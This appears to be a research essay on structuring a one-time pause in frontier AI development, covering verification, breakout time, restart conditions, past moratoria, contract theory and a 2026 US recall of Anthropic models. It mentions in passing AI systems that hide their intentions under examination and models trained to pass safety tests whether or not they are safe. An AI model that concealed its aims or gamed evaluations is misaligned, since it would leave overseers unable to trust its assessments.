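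The cost of monitoring will probably not stay constant either. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that the hardest part of enforcing an AI agreement is finding undeclared chips, and that this gets harder as dangerous training needs fewer of them. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued through a two-year pause, inspectors would by the end be looking for data centers about a ninth of the original size. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement therefore also bans research into such algorithms, so inspectors would have to check for that research too.

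Gan leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make an agreement harder. Better inspection technology would make it easier, and so might the prospect of renewing the agreement, which a one-time bargain rules out.

### If there can be only one pause

A government that can never ask for another pause has good reason to make this one long, because it doesn't know how much safety research it will need. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. The pause in Plan A lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040. But in Gan's model, cheating becomes easier the longer a pause lasts, which favors a shorter one.

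A fixed end date could extend the limit beyond 18.9 months, because a country that starts cheating late runs out of time. If everyone restarts in month 26, a secret program that begins in month 19 or later will still be behind. So with Gan's numbers, a pause planned for slightly under 26 months could hold to the end, although the follower might still gain something by narrowing the gap. In a three-year pause, there would be a long period from month 19 when cheating could succeed and the two countries would not pay for enough monitoring to prevent it. They would know this in advance, but Gan solves each review date separately, so the model does not show whether expecting the agreement to fail would lead them to start cheating earlier.

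Without the no-further-pause promise, two governments could pause for two years, restart, and pause again once they knew more. A leader that develops faster than its rival could then rebuild some of its lead between pauses, and with it some of the response window.

One advantage of a shorter first pause is that developers will accept a weaker promise against a second one, as the invented example from the domestic bargain shows. Suppose the danger of foreign cheating halves the length of the first pause, cutting its value to the government from 25 to 12.5 and its cost to the developers from 10 to 5. The developers will now sign if the probability of a second pause is below one in three, rather than one in six. A breach penalty of 15, previously too small to satisfy them, is now enough, since they expect −5 − (0.3 × 30) = −14 with the deal and −15 without it. The government expects 12.5 + 0.2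 × (20 − 15) + 0.1 × (100 − 15) = 22, well below the 32.5 it expected from the full-length pause. But a short pause works better with this weak promise than with a strong one, because the government still gains from breaking it to order a second pause over a disputed danger.

The countries could also try halting data center construction. If the follower's compute stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop falling. The restart would also be less abrupt. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left over from an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. But developers would give up far more than in an ordinary pause, during which they could keep expanding to sell their existing models. The investors who wanted a predictable future for their data centers would also object.

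### Borrowing from the Iran deal

Arms control experts use a related measure called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a forbidden weapon if it dropped all restraint. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applied the idea to AI but left open how long breakout time would have to be. A September 2026 proposal, modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, called for two to three years, so that the true breakout time would be at least one year even if the estimate was badly wrong.

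Under this proposal, negotiators would first choose the breakout time, which is how long even a skilled and well-funded team would need to build something gravely dangerous, such as AI that can improve itself without human help. They would then work out which models and how many chips they could allow without shortening that time. If someone discovered a better training method, the negotiators would tighten the limits, if necessary by destroying the most capable models. They might have to start by destroying models. The author thought fully self-improving AI was only one to two years off and favored destroying OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest models at the outset.

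Gan keeps the permitted level of capability fixed while the response window shrinks, whereas the September proposal would keep the time fixed and lower the permitted level. The proposal also measures the distance to a dangerous system, not to the rival's frontier as Gan does. This makes it more useful for two equally capable countries, which have no gap between them but may both be years away from danger. It would do less to reassure a government that feared losing even a modest lead.

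The Iran deal shows that negotiators can turn a breakout time into specific limits. They allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Under those limits, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough material for one bomb at its declared sites, up from two or three months before the deal.

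Under that deal, Iran's breakout time would have started to shrink from one year in January 2026, when some of the limits began to expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). President Obama told NPR in 2015 that it might be almost zero by years 13 to 15. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually stopped complying, and by May 2025 its breakout time was probably less than a week. A long breakout time gives a country time to respond to a breach, but it doesn't stop either side from leaving the deal.

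State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that going back to the old limits would not have restored the full year either, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. AI researchers who secretly found a better training method would also keep that knowledge, even if inspectors destroyed every model they had made with it.

The one-year estimate also covered only the sites that Iran had declared, although the US government long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, and chips already exist in huge numbers. Scher and colleagues worry that these chips could make breakout time too short. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. *International Security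 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements that rely on verification alone become unstable if even a short breach could be decisive. An alternative is to build the limits into the chips.

A fixed minimum breakout time fits poorly with a one-time bargain, because developers would be accepting limits that could tighten at any moment and would not know how much they were giving up. They could insist on a cap on how far the limits could tighten, but then the negotiators might be unable to respond to a discovery that made the limits too loose. The requirement could also make the pause hard to end. Once developers start building more capable systems again, breakout time falls below the minimum, so a government that considers two years of warning essential has a reason never to allow the restart.

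## Restarting on time, and what past moratoria did

A government that has promised never to order a second pause has an extra reason to prolong the first, because once AI development restarts, the government can't stop it again without breaking its word. So the promise, which developers want because it gives them certainty, also makes it harder for them to believe that the first pause will end.

In the invented example from the domestic bargain, they have little room for delay. With a breach penalty of 25, they expect to lose 13 by signing and 15 by refusing, which leaves them 2 to spare. Suppose that a pause of twice the planned length costs them another 10. They will then sign only if they think the chance of such an overrun is below one in five. If a pause that never ended would cost them another 200, a chance of about 1% is enough to put them off. (It is about 2% if a pause imposed without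 a deal would be just as likely to become permanent.)

The penalty therefore has to cover a late restart as well as a second pause. But nobody can show that a restart is late without knowing when it was due. The two sides could name a date, set a safety test or leave the decision to a new body.

### How to choose an ending

Finke (2026) compares these options and several others in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI system, which slows development without stopping it. They later raise the cap in steps, and Finke calls whatever triggers a step a "relaxation condition". In a full pause, the first step would be the restart.

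Finke judges each condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy: does it track whether the danger has really shrunk, even when companies are straining to meet it and opponents of AI are straining to prevent that?
- Verifiability: can every country tell when the condition holds, from evidence they all trust?
- Sovereignty: does a country that changes its mind about AI have a plausible way out?
- Precedent: have earlier agreements used such a condition successfully?

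Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world is better prepared for AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
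| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A country withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are rough. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the discussion but medium in the summary table. The high grade for verifying an absence of incidents also looks generous, since Finke admits that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer. Taken literally, that condition might never be met, because people would keep using existing AI during the pause, and one database Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025. Anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident on purpose.

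### A date on the calendar

Of the ways to end a pause, a fixed date is the easiest to enforce in court, but it arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. A fixed date also changes what developers do during the pause.

During the pause, developers can keep buying chips to run the models they already sell. A chip that arrives a month before the restart earns money immediately and can switch to training when the pause ends. Each developer also knows that its rivals will restart on the same day, so one that has not stockpiled chips will begin behind. Under Gan's assumptions about how fast compute grows, a country that kept buying chips for two years would resume research at four times the old pace.

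The unused capacity is usually called a compute overhang. Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that better algorithms can accumulate in the same way. The resulting burst of progress might be riskier than steady development, partly because the world would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems.

*yams's shortform* calls the overhang argument almost indefensible now that AI progress has itself sped up chip manufacturing. If so, a pause would also slow the growth of compute, and the overhang would be smaller than a simple extrapolation suggests, though it would disappear only if compute stopped growing altogether.

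The parties could extend the limits to cover preparations for the restart, although Finke points out that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. They could also raise the training limit gradually so that less depended on a single date, but developers would then want to know whether the gradual increase counted as a second pause. Keeping the date secret would also discourage stockpiling, but it would remove the certainty that led developers to accept the bargain.

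Finke's version of the fixed limit ends with a conference that votes on an extension, and Finke expects interested groups to organize around that vote. A one-time bargain can't include such a vote, because to a developer an extension is a second pause.

### A test of safety

If a test decides when the pause ends, the pause lasts as long as the danger does, at least in theory. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence include cases where tests can reveal how risky a system is. In those cases, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

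The tests in that model are weak, however. A system's chance of failing a test equals its true chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time. Such tests can distinguish a very dangerous system from one that is not obviously dangerous, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, a difference that might matter a great deal to a government.

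Real tests have also made AI systems look safer than they were. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected AI system to produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a pause that ended after the first result would have ended too soon.

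Someone must also decide what to test. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept its estimate, because they could be more or less cautious than the council or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI. The council could instead judge narrower questions, much as mathematicians judge solutions to a published list of prize problems. It might ask for proof that a system cannot produce certain outputs, or for a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers. Many AI developers treat such a proof as intractable, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to state the second problem precisely.

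A hard test protects the public from a premature restart, but developers may never pass it. A major fear about advanced AI is that a system will hide its intentions even under close examination. If the test requires proof that a system is not doing this, the government has in practice agreed to a ban. An easier test gives developers a realistic chance of passing, but also a strong incentive to train systems that pass whether or not they are safe.

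Finke surveyed eight agreements, including the main nuclear, biological and climate treaties, and found none that specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave before the goal is reached.

### A new body

Finke's own recommendation is a five-year agreement. During those years, a new organization works out what would make further development safe and proposes conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A country can also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

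The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members did not yet know enough to set binding limits, so they committed to research, and the Montreal Protocol set the limits two years later. Because AI moves so much faster than ozone depletion, Finke reverses the order, so that the parties set limits first and then work out how to lift them.

This is sensible for governments that know too little to write a good test today. It is less attractive to a developer, which has to stop now and learn years later what it must do to restart. The organization might also be too cautious, because people will blame it if it approves a system that causes a disaster, but few will notice the benefits lost if it holds back a safe one.

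Finke guards against this by leaving the final decision to the parties. But they might reject the proposed conditions and also fail to agree on an extension. If the agreement then lapses, a country that wants to restart only has to reject every proposal until the five years are up. If it continues, a country that wants a permanent ban can do the same. In the domestic version, Congress and the president could block each other in the same way. So the clause that sets what happens when the parties can't agree may matter more than the conditions.

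### Plan A and the MIRI draft

The two international plans that most resemble the bargain would end their halts differently. Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, begins with a deal between the United States and China in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to an unofficial guide, *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world first stops new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system in which all frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan stops development again in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms the top human experts.

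Plan A therefore contains two pauses, and the second is the important one. A government that had won agreement to the first by promising there would be no other could not carry out the plan.

Plan A's restart date is also less firm than the title suggests. In the story, the problems are solved in 2040. But if nobody has worked out by then how to make AI reliably do what people intend (the alignment problem), the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, as Rodriguez and Cox note.

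MIRI's draft agreement has no schedule for ending the pause. Finke reports that the conditions for ending it include an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious global project to develop AI under international monitoring. A consensus may be a long way off. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on what would make AI safe, but expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority. The global project might need more cooperation than countries have ever achieved. If a particular country must join the project before the pause can end, it can prolong the pause by staying out.

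Plan A raises the opposite concern from the developers', that a long pause will end too early. In a passage quoted in *A Short Summary*, it points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years, and says that even a well-run full stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. It prefers resuming under good conditions to waiting for that collapse. It says the choice depends on how stable a deal between the two countries would be, and on whether more capable AI would help researchers make AI safe. Someone who expects the deal to last and doubts that more capable AI would help should prefer the full stop.

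Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a way to begin that would suit either plan. The United States would pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. The restart date would therefore depend on how the US government judged China's intentions.

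### Would a pause harden into a ban?

A temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding at the start that it should. Legislators could extend it, or replace it with rules so strict that nobody could satisfy them. Germany did something similar with nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, its government suspended a plan to keep the country's reactors running longer and shut down the oldest ones, at first for three months. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three stopped in April 2023. (An earlier government had already planned to give up nuclear power, so the three months revived an old policy more than they created a new one.)

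The overhang could make this worse. The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities officials expect when it ends, and the stronger their reason to extend it again.

Bostrom lists the "de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could backfire. He suggests that a government might postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain the swimmer's behavior only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute. The launch could keep being postponed even if every individual's preferences were consistent over time. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then others in the same position will have replaced them.

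Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay, so the danger depends on who is pausing. When a leading company stops on its own, the pause ends once a rival catches up. A government can pause for longer. A tightly enforced global agreement carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because the enforcement that prevents cheating also stops development everywhere else and so removes the competitive pressure to end the pause.

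In the essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause could become permanent even if governments were willing to end it. On this view, rapid progress in AI depends on huge investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum, and restarting would be difficult, leaving only the slow improvement of chips as a source of progress.

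This is nearly the reverse of the overhang argument, in which the restart is dangerously fast. Both could be right about different pauses. If companies can go on selling their models and investors know when training will resume, investors will probably keep funding data centers, and the overhang is the bigger concern. If nobody knows whether training will ever resume, investors may leave, as wolajacy expects. A vague ending could therefore help cause the ban that developers fear.

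Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to stop AI development for an extremely long time, because there would be plenty of time to restart and people are unlikely to forget something so valuable. Grace compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Those who worry also assume, oddly, that people today will choose better than later people, who will know more.

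That is a good reply for humanity as a whole, but it does little to reassure a developer. A pause that ran ten years too long would be brief by Grace's standard, but it could still ruin a company that had borrowed to build data centers for a restart in year two.

Other supporters of a pause reply that a serious global pause would have no fixed length, and that governments would lift it when they agreed that AI was safe or agreed to take the risk. Some supporters also want the pause to make further progress in chips and algorithms taboo, which would prevent an overhang but do little to make a restart easier. Others hope the pause will be very long. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes a global pause "hopefully lasting decades", which people might use to research alignment or to fortify the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Wanting this is not dishonest, but a government whose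 allies say it openly will have trouble persuading developers that it wants only a year.

### Four moratoria

Both sides can cite earlier halts. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. He would renew the halt a year at a time if the Soviet Union also refrained and the talks made progress, including on inspections. Britain joined. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of 1959 and then let it expire, saying the United States was free to test but would announce any resumption in advance.

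This moratorium formally ended on schedule, but none of the three countries tested for another twenty months. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and within about two months it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest explosion ever made. A series that size takes long preparation. The United States managed an underground test in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere over the Pacific until the following April. So the lack of a fixed restart date had not prevented preparation, and it had left the Soviet Union ready to resume when the United States was not.

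In March 1962, President Kennedy said that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium." A 1963 treaty permanently banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and the United States stayed ready to resume the banned tests in case the treaty failed. A later halt better supports the fear that a temporary pause will become permanent. In 1992, Congress ordered a nine-month pause in all American nuclear tests. President Clinton extended it, and the country then went more than thirty years without a nuclear explosion.

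The moratorium on recombinant DNA came from researchers. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiments, one of which was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The halt was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The group also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976.

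The recombinant DNA moratorium is the clearest case of a moratorium that ended on its own terms. It had several advantages that an AI pause would lack. The researchers who stopped also helped write the conditions for restarting, few of them had money at stake, and engineers knew how to build the main safeguards, such as sealed laboratories. Even so, another halt followed within weeks. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months. It then extended the halt for three more, and allowed the experiments in February 1977 under a local law. A federal promise of no further pauses would have done little for those laboratories unless it also bound the city.

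The US government has twice paused gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities. In October 2014, the Obama administration stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on the research. It affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. The department of health adopted a review process in December 2017, 38 months after the pause began, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, as the stated condition provided.

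In May 2025, President Trump ordered a second pause, covering a broader range of research. He gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing policy, and the pause was to last at least until it did. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. The sequence fits the view, also found in *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP*, that one pause makes another more likely, but the pandemic between the two pauses, which many people blamed on a laboratory, probably did more to bring about the second than the example of the first.

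The whaling moratorium has lasted well past its review date. In July 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The commission was to assess the effects on whale populations by 1990 at the latest and consider setting other limits. Its scientists developed a cautious formula for calculating safe catches. When the commission failed to adopt it in 1993, the chair of its scientific committee resigned. The commission accepted the formula a year later but has never used it to allow commercial whaling, and the zero limits remain.

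By then, many members had come to oppose whaling whether or not the populations could withstand it, so scientific evidence on that question could no longer settle the dispute. The same could happen to an AI pause if governments adopted it to prevent a catastrophe and voters came to value it for protecting their jobs.

Yet Norway, which had formally objected to the whaling ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006, and Japan in 2019, after leaving the commission. This gives some support to Grace, since the countries that wanted whales badly enough found a way to hunt them. Far more countries and companies want advanced AI than wanted whale meat in the 1980s, so a ban on it would face much stronger pressure.

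Four selected cases can't show how often moratoria end on time, but they suggest looking at who has to act to end or extend one. Eisenhower's halt expired unless he renewed it, and in the end he didn't. The whaling ban continues unless three quarters of the members who vote agree to change it, so just over a quarter can keep it in place indefinitely. The two research pauses ended when a government agency issued rules, which took about two years in one case and more than three in the other. Developers would do best with a pause that expires unless a large majority votes to extend it. A government that expected to need more time would want a pause that continues unless a large majority votes to end it, especially if it could never order another.

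## Dangers the agreement cannot describe in advance

The two sides can agree in advance on how the first pause ends, because they know it has to end, but they can't do the same for dangers that appear after the restart. Lawyers could list the dangers people already worry about, such as AI help with biological weapons, and attach a response to each. But the list would probably miss something, and somebody would then have to decide how to respond.

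### Who decides

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) builds a theory of the firm on this problem. Specific rights are those a contract lists, and residual rights of control cover everything else. In this theory, owning something means holding the residual rights of control over it. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, and the contract doesn't mention a second printing. If the publisher then finds that more copies would sell, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print them.

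The publisher will probably get the extra copies anyway, because the printer will agree for a price. But who holds control affects that price, and the price affects what each side is willing to invest beforehand.

In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers sign a contract, and then each makes an investment that the contract can't specify. Later it becomes clear which decisions matter. Whoever has control may make them alone, but the managers can also negotiate something better and split the gain equally. If a is what a manager invests and B is that manager's benefit after paying for it, the manager invests up to the point where

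½ × ∂B/∂a (if the talks fail) + ½ × ∂B/∂a (if the talks succeed) = 0

Talks always succeed in this model, but each manager still gives half the weight to what would happen if the talks failed. That outcome depends on who is in control. The managers would do better together if each gave all the weight to the outcome when talks succeed.

A pause bargain has the same structure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer is considering an extra data center that costs 12 and will earn 20 if training continues. An unlisted danger then appears and turns out to be trivial, so a halt would help nobody. If the government has the right to decide whether to halt training, it can threaten to do so anyway, and the developer gives up half of the 20 to avoid it. A developer who foresees this won't spend 12 to get 10, so the data center goes unbuilt even though no halt would have happened.

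Now suppose the developers have the right to decide whether to halt, and the danger is so grave that a halt would be best for the two sides combined. The government has to buy the halt from them, and the price depends on what they would earn by carrying on. An extra data center raises those earnings by 20 and the price by 10. If it costs 8, a developer will build it to get the higher payment, even though the halt will leave it unused.

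Under Grossman and Hart's assumptions, the side in control generally invests too much and the other side too little. If each side controls its own assets, both invest moderately or both invest too little. (The international bargain starts this way because each government controls its own laboratories.) The government's investments include inspectors and scientists who can judge a new model. If it can't act on their findings, it has less reason to hire them.

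Safety spending follows a different pattern, because the threat of a second pause encourages it when the government keeps the power to order one but uses it only for good cause. In the main example, suppose safety research would cut the probability of a grave danger from 0.1 to 0.05 and make calm more likely instead. If the government orders a second pause whatever the news, or can never order one, the research doesn't save developers from a pause. If it pauses only for grave dangers, the research benefits them by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Developers have other reasons to spend on safety, including lawsuits and their own survival. But the threat of a pause also gives them a reason to hide any grave danger they find.

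The insurance industry provides some evidence for the theory. Independent agents earn little on a first sale and make their money when customers renew. An insurer can drive those customers away by raising prices or letting service decline, and no contract can list all the ways it might do so. An agent who owns the client list is safer because they can take the clients to another insurer. Grossman and Hart therefore expected agents to own the list where renewals depend on the agents' efforts. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where renewals do depend on those efforts, but only about 12% in life insurance, where customers switch less. Other explanations could fit these numbers. Developers in a pause bargain are in much the same position as the agents, since they give something up first and get their return later. Unless they can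 move abroad, they have nothing like a client list to take elsewhere.

### A contract that names no dangers

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, questioned whether such gaps have to matter. People who can work out how much to invest must already have some idea of what they might gain or lose. They can therefore write the contract in terms of gains and losses, and fill in the events later. For example, a buyer may not know which product she will need next year but know how much the right one will be worth to her. She and the seller can agree that he will propose a product and that she will either accept it and pay that amount or refuse it and pay nothing. This gives him an incentive to propose the right one.

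In the main example, the developers lose 30 from a second pause. Without naming any dangers, the two sides could agree that the government may order a second pause if it is worth more than 30 to the government. But the government would always claim that the pause was worth more than that.

Maskin and Tirole deal with this through a system of challenges. Suppose the danger is disputed, so a pause is worth only 20 to the government, but the government reports 100. If the developers challenge the report, the government must pay them a large penalty and then choose between the pause and a sum of money, say 60. A government that valued the pause at 100 would choose the pause, so one that takes the money shows that it exaggerated. If it chooses the pause, the challenge fails, and the developers must pay twice the penalty to an outsider. They therefore won't challenge a report they know to be true.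 A government that foresees this will report honestly, and nobody will pay a penalty.

The scheme can recover only facts that still affect what somebody wants. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not. Nobody cares about the color itself, so the two sides can't base the worker's pay on it unless they thought of it when they wrote the contract. Similarly, the parties to a pause might want to treat a danger caused by a developer's carelessness differently from one caused by bad luck. If both call for the same response, no later challenge will reveal which it was.

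Renegotiation is a more serious weakness, as Maskin and Tirole acknowledge, because it removes the threat that kept the government honest. When a challenge fails, the developers owe a large sum to an outsider. Both sides would rather share that money, so they will make a new deal before anybody pays it. A government that foresees this may choose the pause even though it is worth only 20, because it can then make a valid challenge fail and collect part of the sum.

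Hart and Moore (1999) based their reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, on this point. In their model, the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, and the best contract can be no contract.

Maskin and Tirole thought that rational parties could get around the problem. The parties could register the contract publicly, with a clause that lets either one collect a large sum by exposing a secret second deal. They could also make the fine for a failed challenge a gamble between them. The right gamble would frighten a cautious challenger but be worth nothing to the other party, who would then have no reason to make a valid challenge fail. Maskin and Tirole granted, though, that renegotiation is "both important and pervasive" in practice.

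These remedies work better between two companies than between a company and a government. In the domestic bargain, the government would register the contract with itself, and it could change the law that made the contract binding. Between the United States and China, nobody could enforce the fines. Scott's *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* objects more broadly that schemes of this kind depend on perfect and costless enforcement, whereas real courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did.

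Dangers that nobody has imagined are the easier case for Maskin and Tirole, because their contract doesn't have to describe anything. But the parties do need to estimate probabilities. In the main example, the developers sign only if the chance of a second pause is less than one in six, and it is hard to see how anybody could estimate that chance for a danger nobody had thought of.

Many of the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system that hides its intentions, are ones they imagined years ago but can't prove to an outsider. The challenges can work when both sides know a fact that neither can prove, but they fail if only one side knows it or if the two sides disagree about the same evidence. An AI company's engineers may understand a model far better than officials do, while the officials may have intelligence reports that the company has never seen. Developers who don't know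 how much the government values a pause would take an enormous risk by challenging the government.

For both reasons, Hart and Moore's account seems to fit a pause bargain better, especially since the two sides would almost certainly talk again once a danger appeared. Maskin and Tirole's account can still help whoever drafts the promise, since a threshold for how bad things must be will probably stay useful longer than a list of dangers.

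### What counts as a second pause

Even if the government promised, without exceptions, not to impose a second pause, it could still stop training without ordering anybody to halt. If only an explicit order counts as a second pause, the promise is nearly worthless to developers, but a definition that covers every delay would rule out most regulation.

A workable definition has to lie somewhere between. One possibility is to define a second pause as any government measure, or combination of measures, that prevents a developer from training a more capable system for more than 90 days in any year, unless the same rule applies to other industries. The 90-day limit is arbitrary. A government that wanted nine months of testing before each large training run would ask for a much longer one, and developers might ask for a shorter one.

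Under this definition, a cap on the computing power used in training breaks the promise only if it is low enough. A cap at ten times the largest training run so far might stop nobody for a while, whereas a cap at a tenth of that run would stop everybody at first. But if algorithms keep improving as fast as Scher and colleagues estimate, even the low cap might no longer be a pause after about two years. To judge whether it still was, a court would need to know how good the developers' latest methods were, and it would have to get that information mainly from the developers. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Amodei considers limits on training compute easier to game than checkpoints based on what a model can do.

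A license that takes two years breaks the promise, even if no official has told anyone to stop. The government may say that the application was incomplete, and sometimes it will be right. A 90-day deadline would help, after which the developer could go ahead if the regulator had not decided. But an understaffed regulator could then let a dangerous system through by missing the deadline.

A refused power connection is harder to judge. The grid may really be full, and the utility that refuses may have nothing to do with the government that made the promise. If every refusal counted, AI companies would have a claim to electricity that even hospitals lack. Under the definition, a refusal therefore counts only if an aluminum smelter that needed as much power would have got it. A government that wanted to pause AI quietly might still find a rule that applies to everyone on paper but in practice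 affects only data centers.

Recalling one model does not break the promise, because the developer can keep training others. But a recall may hurt the developer more than a short halt in training would, because it cuts off the revenue that pays for the next model.

### The recall of June 2026

The US government did something close to this on June 12, 2026, when it issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive applied even to the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody to be sure of complying, but its other models stayed available.

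Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known security flaws, and it found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. Although the danger was of a familiar kind and the company had seen it demonstrated, the company and the government still disagreed about how serious it was.

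Two weeks after the order, the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models less than three weeks after imposing them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

The order was short and did not forbid training, so it was not a second pause under the definition above, though it may have slowed some work by taking the models away from foreign staff. But a company that can't sell its next model has much less reason to train it, and Anthropic warned that the same standard, applied broadly, could "essentially halt" new frontier models (Reed, 2026, *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak*).

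Developers would therefore want the definition to cover bans on releasing new models as well as on training them. The government should hesitate to agree, because safety regulators routinely block the release of dangerous products. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company objected that this order had not come through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute.

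A developer relying on a promise might worry most about how easily the government acted. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The directive was compulsory and used national security powers the government already had. A promise not to use some new power to order pauses would not have restricted those powers.

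The affair also affected models that did not yet exist. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and "future models", The Jerusalem Post reported. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers." Because the government had only made a request, OpenAI would have had trouble proving a breach even if the definition had covered releases. Any definition that depends on government measures has this weakness, because a company that fears an order may comply before the government issues one.

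### What the government gives up

A definition that covers more measures gives developers more certainty, but the government loses more. Part of that loss is option value, the benefit of deciding after the news arrives instead of before.

In the main example, a second pause is worth 5 − 30 = −25 to the two sides combined if everything is calm, −10 if the danger is disputed and 70 if it is grave. If they had to decide on the day of signing, they would choose never to pause again, because committing to a second pause regardless of the news would lose them 12.5 on average. If they can wait for the news, they pause only for a grave danger, which has a probability of 0.1, so waiting is worth 0.1 × 70 = 7 on average. They lose this 7 if the government always keeps its promise not to pause again.

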